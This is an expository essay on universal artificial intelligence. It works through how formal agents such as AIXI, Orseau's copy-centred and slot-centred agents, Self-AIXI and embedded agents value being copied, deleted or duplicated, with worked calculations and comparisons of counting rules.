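In the copy/paste/delayed-delete environment, action 1 turns the agent in slot i into two agents. The copy in slot i observes a reward of 0, and the environment deletes it after its next action, whatever that action is. The copy in slot i + 1 observes a reward of R and then faces the same choice again. At most two agents exist at once.

The copy-centred agent gives each copy a weight of one half. Let V be the value of always copying. The doomed copy contributes nothing, and the other receives R and then faces the same situation, so

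V = ½ · 0 + ½ (R + γV)

which gives V = R / (2 − γ). Always staying is worth R′ / (1 − γ). The agent only has to compare these two policies, because a copy that survives faces the same choice as before. It copies if

R > R′ (2 − γ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, R must be more than 11 times R′, and with γ = 0.99, more than 101 times. (Orseau's printed proof mislabels the action, the two rewards and the destination slot, but his final formula follows from the definitions.)

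The factor (2 − γ) / (1 − γ) equals 1 + 1 / (1 − γ). Staying for ever is worth R′ / (1 − γ), so the required reward is R′ plus the value of staying for ever. If γ is 0.9 and R′ is 1, staying for ever is worth 10, and the agent moves only for a reward above 11. In the cut/paste environment, the same agent would move for 1.1. Orseau concludes that even the "ephemeral" existence of another agent strongly affects the copy-centred agent's behaviour.

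A more patient agent demands a larger reward R for being copied, because the value of staying grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Each copying halves the weight on the lineage that continues, so after ten copyings that lineage has 1/1,024 of the original weight. Even without discounting, the rewards from always copying add up to R/2 + R/4 + R/8 and so on, which never exceeds R.

The doomed copy's zero reward is only part of the reason the threshold is high. If that copy also received R during its extra step, always copying would be worth 2R / (2 − γ), and the threshold at γ = 0.9 would still be 5.5R′. The rest of the reason is that half of the weight goes to a copy that has no future after that step.

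The averaging causes this penalty, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the agent counted every copy fully instead of dividing a weight of 1 among them. The value of always copying would then satisfy

V = 0 + (R + γV)

so V would be R / (1 − γ), and the agent would copy whenever R is greater than R′. The doomed copy would add nothing to the value, but it would also take nothing away from the other copy. Averaging is what makes a second agent with no future costly.

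Orseau introduced the averaging because the total reward can be infinite when the number of copies keeps growing. That cannot happen here, since there are never more than two agents at a time. The factor of 11 is therefore the cost of a safeguard that this environment does not need. Other ways of dividing the weight give other prices. If the new copy has weight w, the condition for copying becomes

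R > R′ (1 − γw) / (w (1 − γ))

which is about 2.1R′ when w is 0.9 and γ is 0.9.

The equal-weights agent demands the same reward to teleport as an ordinary AIMU would demand to accept a coin flip that brings either R and another offer, or 0 and then death. The copy-centred agent therefore treats the certain survival of one copy like an even chance of dying. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument that a second copy takes nothing away from the first has a reason to prefer the full count here.

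The slot-centred agents refuse to teleport, whatever reward is offered for it. If an agent copies itself, its current slot receives a reward of 0 and the environment then deletes the agent there, so copying is worth 0. Staying is worth more than 0 if R′ is greater than 0. Orseau proves this for the dynamic agent, and the same reasoning applies to the static agent in slot 1.

### Why AIXI never expects to be the deleted copy

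AIXI does not weigh copies, because each of its hypotheses describes a single agent. One such hypothesis, environment q, always fits the cut/paste environment. In q, action 0 always gives R′ and action 1 always gives R. Orseau proves that for rewards between 0 and 1, and for any small margin ε, there is a history after which AIXI moves if R exceeds R′ by more than ε, and one after which it stays if R′ exceeds R by more than ε.

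The proof divides the environments that fit the history into two sets. The first set, with total weight w, contains q and all environments that no future actions could distinguish from it. The remaining environments, with total weight u, disagree with q about the results of some future actions. No future is worth more than 1 / (1 − γ), so the environments that disagree can change the comparison by at most u / (1 − γ). AIXI therefore moves if

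R − R′ > (u / w) · 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, it is enough for u to be less than a thousandth of w. A tutor can achieve this by choosing actions that test the rival environments in order of weight, starting with the heaviest. Each environment that makes a false prediction is ruled out.

The theorem shows only that such histories exist. It does not guarantee that AIXI will experience one, because AIXI can stop exploring too soon and never take the necessary actions. A dogmatic prior under which moving appears to end all reward could keep AIXI in slot 1 however large R is.

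The same result holds when the environment copies the agent and later deletes one of the copies. Any AIXI agent that can still trigger a copying has received a reward of R every time it took action 1. Its history is identical to one from the cut/paste environment, so it makes the same choice. Orseau attributes this to "a kind of 'anthropic effect'", since any AIXI agent that can be asked what it would do is the one that survived all the earlier copyings. He adds that AIXI never expects to be deleted.

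The following derivation, which applies Bayes' rule and is not in Orseau's paper, shows how the survivor becomes so confident. Compare two of AIXI's hypotheses:

- A: copying always pays R.
- B: copying pays R half the time, and otherwise pays 0 and the observations then end.

Each reward of R had probability 1 under hypothesis A and one half under B, so each copying the agent survives doubles the odds of A against B. After 20 copyings, the odds have grown by a factor of 1,048,576.

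This can reverse AIXI's decision. Let γ be 0.9, R be 0.6 and R′ be 0.5, and suppose that A and B are the only hypotheses. Staying is worth 5. Always copying is worth 6 under A but only about 0.55 under B, so AIXI copies itself only if B has less than about 18 per cent of the weight. Suppose B starts with 1,000 times the weight of A, so that AIXI refuses, and an operator then forces it to copy itself repeatedly. After 12 rounds, the survivor still gives B about 20 per cent of the weight and would refuse if it had the choice. After 13 rounds, 13 copies have received a reward of 0, but the survivor gives B only about 11 per cent of the weight and copies itself voluntarily from then on.

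Martin and colleagues call a similar effect in their work on death an "observation selection effect". In their model, an agent that dies receives no further observations, but in Orseau's environment the doomed copy does receive evidence of the danger, because observing 0 after action 1 refutes hypothesis A. It can update its weights and take one more action before the environment deletes it.

The doomed copy cannot pass this evidence on, because Orseau's framework does not allow copies to interact. Even evidence of copying might not change AIXI's choice. Suppose, after each copying, the environment showed the survivor a film of the other robot erasing its memory. The survivor's history would then fit the hypothesis that action 1 brings a reward of R and a film. AIXI's formula has no term for the rewards of the robot in the film, so AIXI could learn to predict the film perfectly and still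 copy itself.

Whether AIXI is making a mistake depends on the counting rule. If the agent's future is whatever happens to the new copy, hypothesis A is correct. If both copies count equally, B is correct and AIXI is badly overconfident. The convergence theorem permits such an error in a copy with so little of the total weight. Orseau's description of AIXI as "optimistic" assumes that the doomed copy should count. He is more cautious in his slides, where he puts a question mark after "anthropic bias".

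### Learners that consider only copying environments

The learning versions of Orseau's agents use a mixture of multi-slot environments instead of AIXI's mixture of single-slot ones. Orseau expects, but does not prove, that they will behave much like AIXI if the mixture includes all computable multi-slot environments. His reasons are that the agents' observations contain no information about copying and that every environment in AIXI's mixture has equivalents in the multi-slot framework.

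The copy-centred learner's expectation depends on its prior. Suppose the learner considers only the cut/paste environment and the copying environment. As with the universal environment, some slot was certain to hold the survivor's history in either case, so surviving leaves the odds between them at their prior value. For AIXI, by contrast, surviving halves the odds of hypothesis B against A.

If the copying environment's program is ten bits longer than the cut/paste environment's, the copying environment always has 1/1,024 of the cut/paste environment's weight. With γ = 0.9, the learner then copies if R is more than about 1.001 times R′, which is almost exactly what AIXI would do. On a reference machine where the copying environment's program is three bits shorter, the threshold is about 5.2 times R′. More copying would not change either threshold.

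To make the agents take copying into account, Orseau restricts the learner's hypotheses to environments in which action 1 creates two copies, one of which receives 0 and is gone a step later. The learner also knows R and R′. The environments differ only in their slot numbers, which are computable functions of the time and the current slot. For example, if an agent in slot 1 takes action 0, one environment might keep it there and another might send it to slot 50.

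Under this restriction, the copy-centred learner makes the same choices as the copy-centred AIMU. Slot numbers do not affect its value function, so every environment in the mixture assigns a given action the same value, and so does their average. With γ = 0.9, it copies only if R is more than 11 times R′. Surviving a thousand copyings would not make it more willing to copy, because the mixture contains no environment without copying that could gain weight. The restriction already supplies the information that AIXI lacked.

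### How a habit becomes permanent

The static slot-centred learner counts only the rewards on slot 1, but it still has to learn which actions would keep it there. It observes only its rewards, which do not reveal which slot it is on.

Suppose copying and staying give the same reward (R = R′), and an operator forces the agent, from its first step, to follow some computable deterministic policy. Orseau proves that if this continues for long enough, the agent will keep following the policy forever by its own choice. For example, an agent that has always copied will go on copying, and the same holds for staying.

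Suppose the operator has made the agent copy at every step. Its value function ignores every environment in which it would already have left slot 1. The remaining environments include "loyal" ones, in which the agent stays in slot 1 if it keeps copying and moves elsewhere if it stops. They also include "late traps", in which copying keeps the agent in slot 1 until a certain step and then moves it elsewhere, although it would have stayed if it had stopped copying in time.

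A late trap drops out of the calculation once its step has passed, so the total weight of the remaining late traps shrinks towards 0. The loyal environments keep their weight as long as the agent continues to copy. Suppose the loyal environments have a weight of 0.01 and the late traps start with a total weight of 0.2, which halves at each step. After five copyings, the late traps have a weight of 0.00625, less than 0.01, so the agent prefers to copy. Some environments keep the agent in slot 1 whatever it does, but these favour neither action because the rewards are equal.

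The agent's observations do not rule out the late traps, because it would have observed the same things if copying had already moved it out of slot 1. It disregards the late traps only because its value function gives no value to futures in which it has left its slot. As Orseau puts it, the agent "believes (or hopes)" that it has always been in the slot that defines its identity.

This belief is false in the true environment. The first copying puts the future survivor in slot 2, and the environment deletes the agent in slot 1 a step later. After 20 copyings the survivor is in slot 21 and still chooses its actions to benefit slot 1. A static slot-centred AIMU in slot 1 would have refused the first copying.

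Orseau writes that the agent learns its identity "by habituation" and continues out of habit and "fear" of the unknown. This resembles the effect of a dogmatic prior, because in both cases the agent never tries the action that seems to threaten its rewards. A dogmatic prior requires a specially chosen reference machine, but Orseau's argument holds for any positive weights on these environments.

The proof assumes equal rewards, but the same inequality allows a small difference. If the loyal environments have 2 per cent of the remaining weight, and the weight of the late traps is negligible, the agent will keep copying even if the reward for staying is up to about 2 per cent higher. The proof gives no guarantee for larger differences. Orseau does not specify how long the operator must force the agent, and he proves no such result for the dynamic slot-centred learner.

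### A thousand nights in the blue room

In the slides, Orseau connects this result to the offer in which you fall asleep in a grey room and are copied. An automatic process sends the left copy to the blue room, where it wakes up with $100,000, and the right copy to the red room, where it dies.

Suppose that someone has forced you to go through this for 1,000 nights without pay, and that you have woken up in the blue room every morning. Orseau asks whether you would accept the paid offer for the next night. He then asks again, but with the left copy going to the red room and the right copy to the blue one on night 1,001. Orseau does not answer either question in his slides, but the agents' definitions suggest some answers.

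If AIXI had gone through those nights, each morning would have doubled the odds it gives to always waking up in the blue room over having an even chance of dying. After 1,000 mornings, those odds would have grown by a factor of about 10^301, and AIXI would accept the money. Its record would be accurate, even though 1,000 other copies had died in the red room.

A copy-centred agent that knows the procedure would not count the mornings as evidence. One copy was certain to wake up in the blue room 1,000 times in a row, and the agent's future still splits equally between the two rooms, so it would make the same decision as on the first night. Swapping the rooms would not change that decision, because one copy would still wake up rich and the other would still die.

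The exchange matters to someone who uses the 1,000 mornings to predict which copy they will be. "I am always the left copy" and "I always wake up in the blue room" fit those mornings equally well, since the left copy went to the blue room every time. On night 1,001, the first rule predicts death and the second predicts $100,000. Orseau's theorem about habits does not cover this case, because the agents in his copying environments observe only their rewards, and nobody can warn them that the rooms will change.

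## Theories that place the agent inside its environment

AIXI and Orseau's teleporting agents compute their actions outside the environment. In the multi-slot framework, the environment can copy and delete an agent's memory, but it does not run the agent's program and cannot edit it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. A program on a real computer, by contrast, is run by the same physical world that sends its observations.

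Several extensions of AIXI include the agent, or at least a model of its behaviour, in the world it reasons about. They differ in whether they can represent one agent with two successors, and in what the agent would maximise in that case.

### Scoring the first program by everything that follows

In 2012, two years before the teleportation papers, Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. In the first, the environment stores the agent's program and memory and can rewrite both, while a separate device still does the agent's calculations. Even with this separate device, no agent can do well in every environment, because for each program there is an environment that detects it and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other program 1. An ordinary environment cannot do this, because it receives only the agent's actions, and different programs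 can act alike.

In the second step, the environment also runs the program. Orseau described the result informally in his interview with MIRI: take a block of memory on some computer or robot, and ask which initial setting of its bits leads to the best expected future. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define the best initial program p* as follows, here in slightly different notation:

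p* = argmax_{p : length(p) ≤ l} V(p)

V(s_1…s_t) = Σ_s ρ(s | s_1…s_t) [ g_{t+1} u(s_1…s_t s) + V(s_1…s_t s) ]

The first state, s_1, is the program p itself. Each later state is what the memory block contains at that step, after any changes the environment has made. The sum is over the possible next states s, and ρ gives their probabilities. The function u assigns the history so far a utility between 0 and 1, and g_{t+1} is the weight of step t + 1, where the weights add up to 1. The distribution ρ can be a universal mixture, preferably one that already includes what people know about the world.

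The limit of l bits applies only to the first program, and after the first step the agent can grow as large as the environment allows. Without this limit, the best first program might be infinitely long, since nothing is known about the world at the start and a longer program can cover more possibilities. The definition needs no limit on computing time, because a slow program acts late.

Unlike AIXI's formula, this recursion has no maximum over actions at any step. Once p is in place, the environment computes everything that happens, including the agent's deliberations. The only choice is which p to use, and the programmers make it. Orseau and Ring add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

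### What the formula does with copies

Orseau and Ring do not discuss copying, but their formula covers it without a new rule. Their later states can include the whole environment, and a state in which two computers run the same program is still a single state, with probability at most 1 however many copies it contains. When the operator copies the agent, the history in which one copy receives 0 and the other receives 1 has probability 1, as in the multi-slot framework.

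To apply the formula, someone must then specify the utility of that history. The formula will select different programs depending on whether u adds the two rewards or is based only on the original computer. The rule for counting rewards is therefore part of the utility function.

One of Orseau and Ring's examples shows how much this choice matters. The world is a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid them.

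Now suppose that a program can make a second heart somewhere else, and that each heart independently survives each step with probability 0.9. A single heart survives for 9 steps on average. Whether a second one is worth making depends on how u treats it:

| Utility at each step | Expected total with one heart | Expected total with two hearts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the original heart survives | 9 | 9 |
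| 1 if at least one heart survives | 9 | 13.7 |
| Half the number of surviving hearts | 4.5 | 9 |

The first utility gives the program no reason to copy its heart. The second makes the copy useful as a backup, and the third values it as much as the original. Orseau and Ring's description of the example fits the first two equally well, because it mentions only one heart. The third differs from their description because it gives a single heart a utility of only one half, so that two hearts do not take u above 1. This upper bound on u also rules out counting every copy fully when the number of copies is unlimited. In 2014, Orseau used averaging to deal with the same problem of infinite totals.

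Scoring whole programs also avoids a problem that the dynamic slot-centred agent had. In the earlier example, that agent turned down an offer to be copied because it correctly predicted that its successor in slot 1 would take an action that was bad for slot 1. If u is the reward on slot 1, the formula gives a higher score to a program that accepts the offer and makes both copies take the other action. The copies re-estimate which slot matters to them only if p includes that step.

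Copies can also interact in this model, by competing for the same memory or passing each other messages, since ρ describes the world as a whole. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring concede that it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about, and that we know too little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Orseau said "don't blame the framework, blame the real world" in response to such complaints in the MIRI interview.

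### When the environment contains another AIXI

The other extensions keep AIXI's histories and rewards and start from a narrower problem. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and an environment that contains a second AIXI is not one of them. AIXI's mixture then gives no weight to the true environment (it lacks a "grain of truth"), which is why Orseau did not let his copies interact.

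Adding the missing hypothesis does not solve the problem, because the addition can change the policies that the agents need to predict. Suppose that two Bayesian agents play a game, and agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its hypotheses. This changes agent 1's predictions, so its best policy may change. If it does, agent 2 must add the new policy to its own hypotheses. That may change agent 2's policy, which would make agent 1's addition out of date. Meulemans and colleagues describe the solution as a fixed point, a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents who reason with that class.

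A grain of truth is worth this effort because of a 1993 theorem by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. The theorem covers repeated games in which the players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. If each player's beliefs give some weight to what the others actually do, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing policy alone.

### Reflective oracles

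In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a device that makes such a class possible. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions a program may be unable to answer itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1, given this input, greater than p?"

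A reflective oracle avoids paradoxes of self-reference by answering at random when the true probability is exactly the query's threshold p. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, M would always output 0, and if it always answered no, M would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is consistent.

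If AIXI's hypotheses are programs that can call a reflective oracle, AIXI can use the same oracle to choose its actions. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses include environments that contain other agents of this kind. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI, and that it gives reflective AIXI an algorithm whose output improves the longer it runs. They think the main weakness of reflective AIXI is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

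The construction guarantees correct prediction along the history that actually occurs, but it does not guarantee good play. In a general environment, an agent can keep falsely believing that any departure from its present policy would be a disaster, as it does under a dogmatic prior. Meulemans and colleagues note that the agents therefore reach an equilibrium only relative to such beliefs.

Reflective oracles solve part of the copying problem by letting an agent predict what its duplicate will do. A program with access to the oracle can work out what reflective AIXI would do after any history, including the agent's own history so far. The hypothesis class therefore contains an environment that starts a duplicate of the agent, with all its memories, on a second computer and lets the two affect each other. But each hypothesis still returns one observation to one agent, and the value function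 adds up only the rewards in that agent's stream, so the agent plans as if the duplicate were somebody else.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own next move

AIXI plans by working out its best action after every possible future. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own behaviour instead. It has the usual mixture of environments, ξ, and a second mixture of policies, ζ, which it updates on its own past actions. At each step it takes

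argmax_a Q(h,a)

where Q(h,a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a now, the environment behaves as ξ predicts, and the agent itself behaves as ζ predicts from then on. Each action is therefore a small improvement on what the agent expected of itself. Since ζ learns from these improved actions, it comes to predict further improvements.

In the earlier example with three steps left, action 0 always gives 0.4, while action 1 gives 1 with probability 0.2 and, if it works once, works every time. AIXI tries action 1 because its expected total is 1.24, against 1.2 for always taking action 0. If ζ predicts that the agent will take action 0 from the next step on, whatever happens, then trying action 1 is worth only 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so Self-AIXI takes action 0. Its prediction about itself comes true, but it never tests the part about what it would do after a success.

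Catt and his co-authors proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that the mixture ζ gives some weight to the agent's true policy. They left open how to build such a mixture, and reflective oracles have since provided a way. Another assumption is that, after an unusual action, the agent's self-prediction does not fall much further short of the best policy than it does after the actions the agent expects to take. They conjectured that all reasonable classes of hypotheses satisfy this, apart from some exotic exceptions.

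Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a reference machine for which an agent like Self-AIXI never approaches the best policy, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. The construction adapts the dogmatic prior, so it again depends on a specially chosen reference machine. An agent avoids this failure if it plans further ahead and calculates more exactly as it gets older.

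Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself (ζ) separate from its beliefs about the world (ξ). Its actions change only the weights in ζ, and its observations change only the weights in ξ. It can therefore learn exactly what it tends to do without concluding anything about a second computer that runs the same program.

### One distribution for actions and observations

The most direct way to connect the two is to treat the whole history, actions included, as one sequence and to apply Solomonoff induction to it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. A hypothesis now predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations, and its weight after history h and action a is proportional to

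2^(−K(ν)) ν(h,a)

where ν(h,a) includes the probabilities that ν gave to the actions. Joint AIXI picks the action with the highest value when it predicts each observation with these weights.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. In the first, the agent's computer and another one both take action 1, and in the second both take action 0. If the agent takes action 1, it rules out the second hypothesis and expects the other computer to take action 1 too, although neither computer affects the other. Philosophers call this general approach evidential decision theory, which selects the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only the action's effects.

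Updating on actions can also do harm. In AIXI, the hypothesis that the environment repeats each action as the next observation loses no weight as long as its predictions are correct. In the joint mixture, this hypothesis must also predict the actions. If it treats them as fair coin flips, the probability it assigns to the whole sequence halves at every step, however well it predicts the observations. A hypothesis that predicts the actions better can then catch up with it.

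Wyeth and Hutter show that this can prevent learning even in a very simple environment. In their example, the environment always returns the last action as the observation, yet for some sequence of actions the joint mixture's probability for the correct observation does not converge to 1. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1 removes this failure and makes the predictions become correct in every deterministic environment of the class. Together, the two theorems imply that the original mixture's error comes from missing probability rather than from probability that stays on the wrong observation. On one reading, the missing probability is the chance the agent continues to give to the sequence being about to end.

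An adversary chose the sequence of actions that causes the problem, and no program can produce it. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, which leaves few guarantees about how it will act. They leave open whether it learns to behave well in practice and whether rescaling also helps in random environments.

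### Embedded agents that satisfy their own assumptions

Meulemans and colleagues build on the same idea, but use hypotheses that include the agent. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, is a joint distribution over actions and observations. Their agent keeps a mixture of universes, updates it on its actions and observations, and follows the policy with the highest value under the mixture's predictions. If the mixture gives some weight to the universe that actually contains the agent, the agent's predictions converge, including those about its own actions.

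Meulemans and colleagues construct suitable classes of universes in two ways. The first uses reflective oracles, which allow planning over an infinite horizon and let different agents have different priors. However, when a program never answers, the oracle may assign the missing probability to either output, regardless of simplicity. The second uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the predictions of the agent's own mixture. They prove that such an inductor exists. It leaves the missing probability unassigned, as Solomonoff induction does, but requires all the agents to share one prior. The number of queries a program makes before each bit of output must also be fixed in advance, so these agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead and can only approximate the values.

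The theory gives a new answer to the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting yields 1 more whatever the other player does, so an agent that treats the other's move as fixed will defect. An embedded agent that is certain it faces its own program expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

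Agents that are merely unsure whether they are identical can learn to do the same. Suppose that two embedded agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each begins with a probability α that the other runs the same policy, and otherwise thinks the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let m be the prior probability that a policy drawn at random would have defected in every round so far. The history of mutual defection has probability m if the policies are identical and m² if they are independent, so the odds that they are identical are α to (1 − α)m. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once identity is more likely than not, which gives the condition that Meulemans and colleagues derive:

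α > m / (1 + m)

If α is 0.1 and m halves in each of the first few rounds, the agents defect four times. By then m is 1/16 and the probability of identity has reached 64 per cent, so they cooperate from the fifth round on. But some policies always defect, so m never falls to zero. If m levels off at 0.2, the threshold stays above 0.16 and the same two agents defect forever.

The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior tends to make α large, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree, whichever reference machine it uses. However, two policies can differ in far more ways than they can be identical, so the length of each description does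 not determine the total weight on either case. That total also depends on the reference machine.

### From identical agents to copied ones

In these examples, a copy is another agent that runs the same policy and has had its own history from the first step. No agent is duplicated partway through its life. The general model has a fixed list of agents, so it contains no event in which one agent becomes two.

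This model can represent the operator's offer, although Meulemans and colleagues do not use it that way. Suppose there are two agents from the start, with the same policy and the same observations until the moment of copying, after which one receives 0 and the other 1. This is close to David Lewis's view that two people exist even before a division. Each agent now has a true universe with ordinary probabilities. But until the split they have the same history, so they have the same beliefs and expect the same reward. If the two universes have programs of equal length and no other universes matter, each agent expects 0.5 and prefers a certain 0.6. If the luckier agent's universe has a program two bits shorter, each expects 0.8 and accepts the offer. The prior therefore sets the weights that a counting rule would otherwise set, and no experience before the split can correct them.

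Treating its own action as evidence does help an agent predict how its copies will treat each other. Suppose that the operator copies an agent, shows both copies the same thing and has them play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that averages its copies' rewards values the offer at 1 if it expects them to defect, and at 2 if it expects them to recognise each other as the same program and cooperate. If refusing paid 1.5, it would refuse in the first case and accept in the second. But predicting how the copies will act doesn't settle whether to average their rewards or add them. If refusing paid 3, an agent that averages would refuse even if it expected cooperation, while one that adds would value the offer at 4 and accept.

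One copy's action also becomes weaker evidence about the other's as their histories diverge. If their program is deterministic, two copies with the same history must take the same action. After different observations, they are running the same program on different inputs, so one copy's action suggests what the other will do but does not determine it.

### Copies that share one task

Alicia Wolfe and colleagues first published work in 2023 on multicopy reinforcement learning, in which an agent copies itself to do a single task better. The agent has to learn when the benefits of another copy outweigh the drawbacks.

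Suppose that each copy completes a task with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and that the task is worth 1 however many copies complete it. The probability that at least one copy succeeds is 0.84 with two copies and 0.936 with three. If making each extra copy subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, the second is worth making because it adds 0.24 to the expected payoff, but the third adds only 0.096 and is not worth making.

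This calculation doesn't require a view about which copy is the agent's future, because the task gives a single reward however many copies succeed. If each successful copy received its own reward of 1, the agent would need such a view. An agent that averaged the copies' rewards would expect 0.6 with any number of copies, so it would never give up 0.1 to make a second. An agent that added the rewards would gain 0.6 and lose 0.1 with each new copy, so it would never stop making them.
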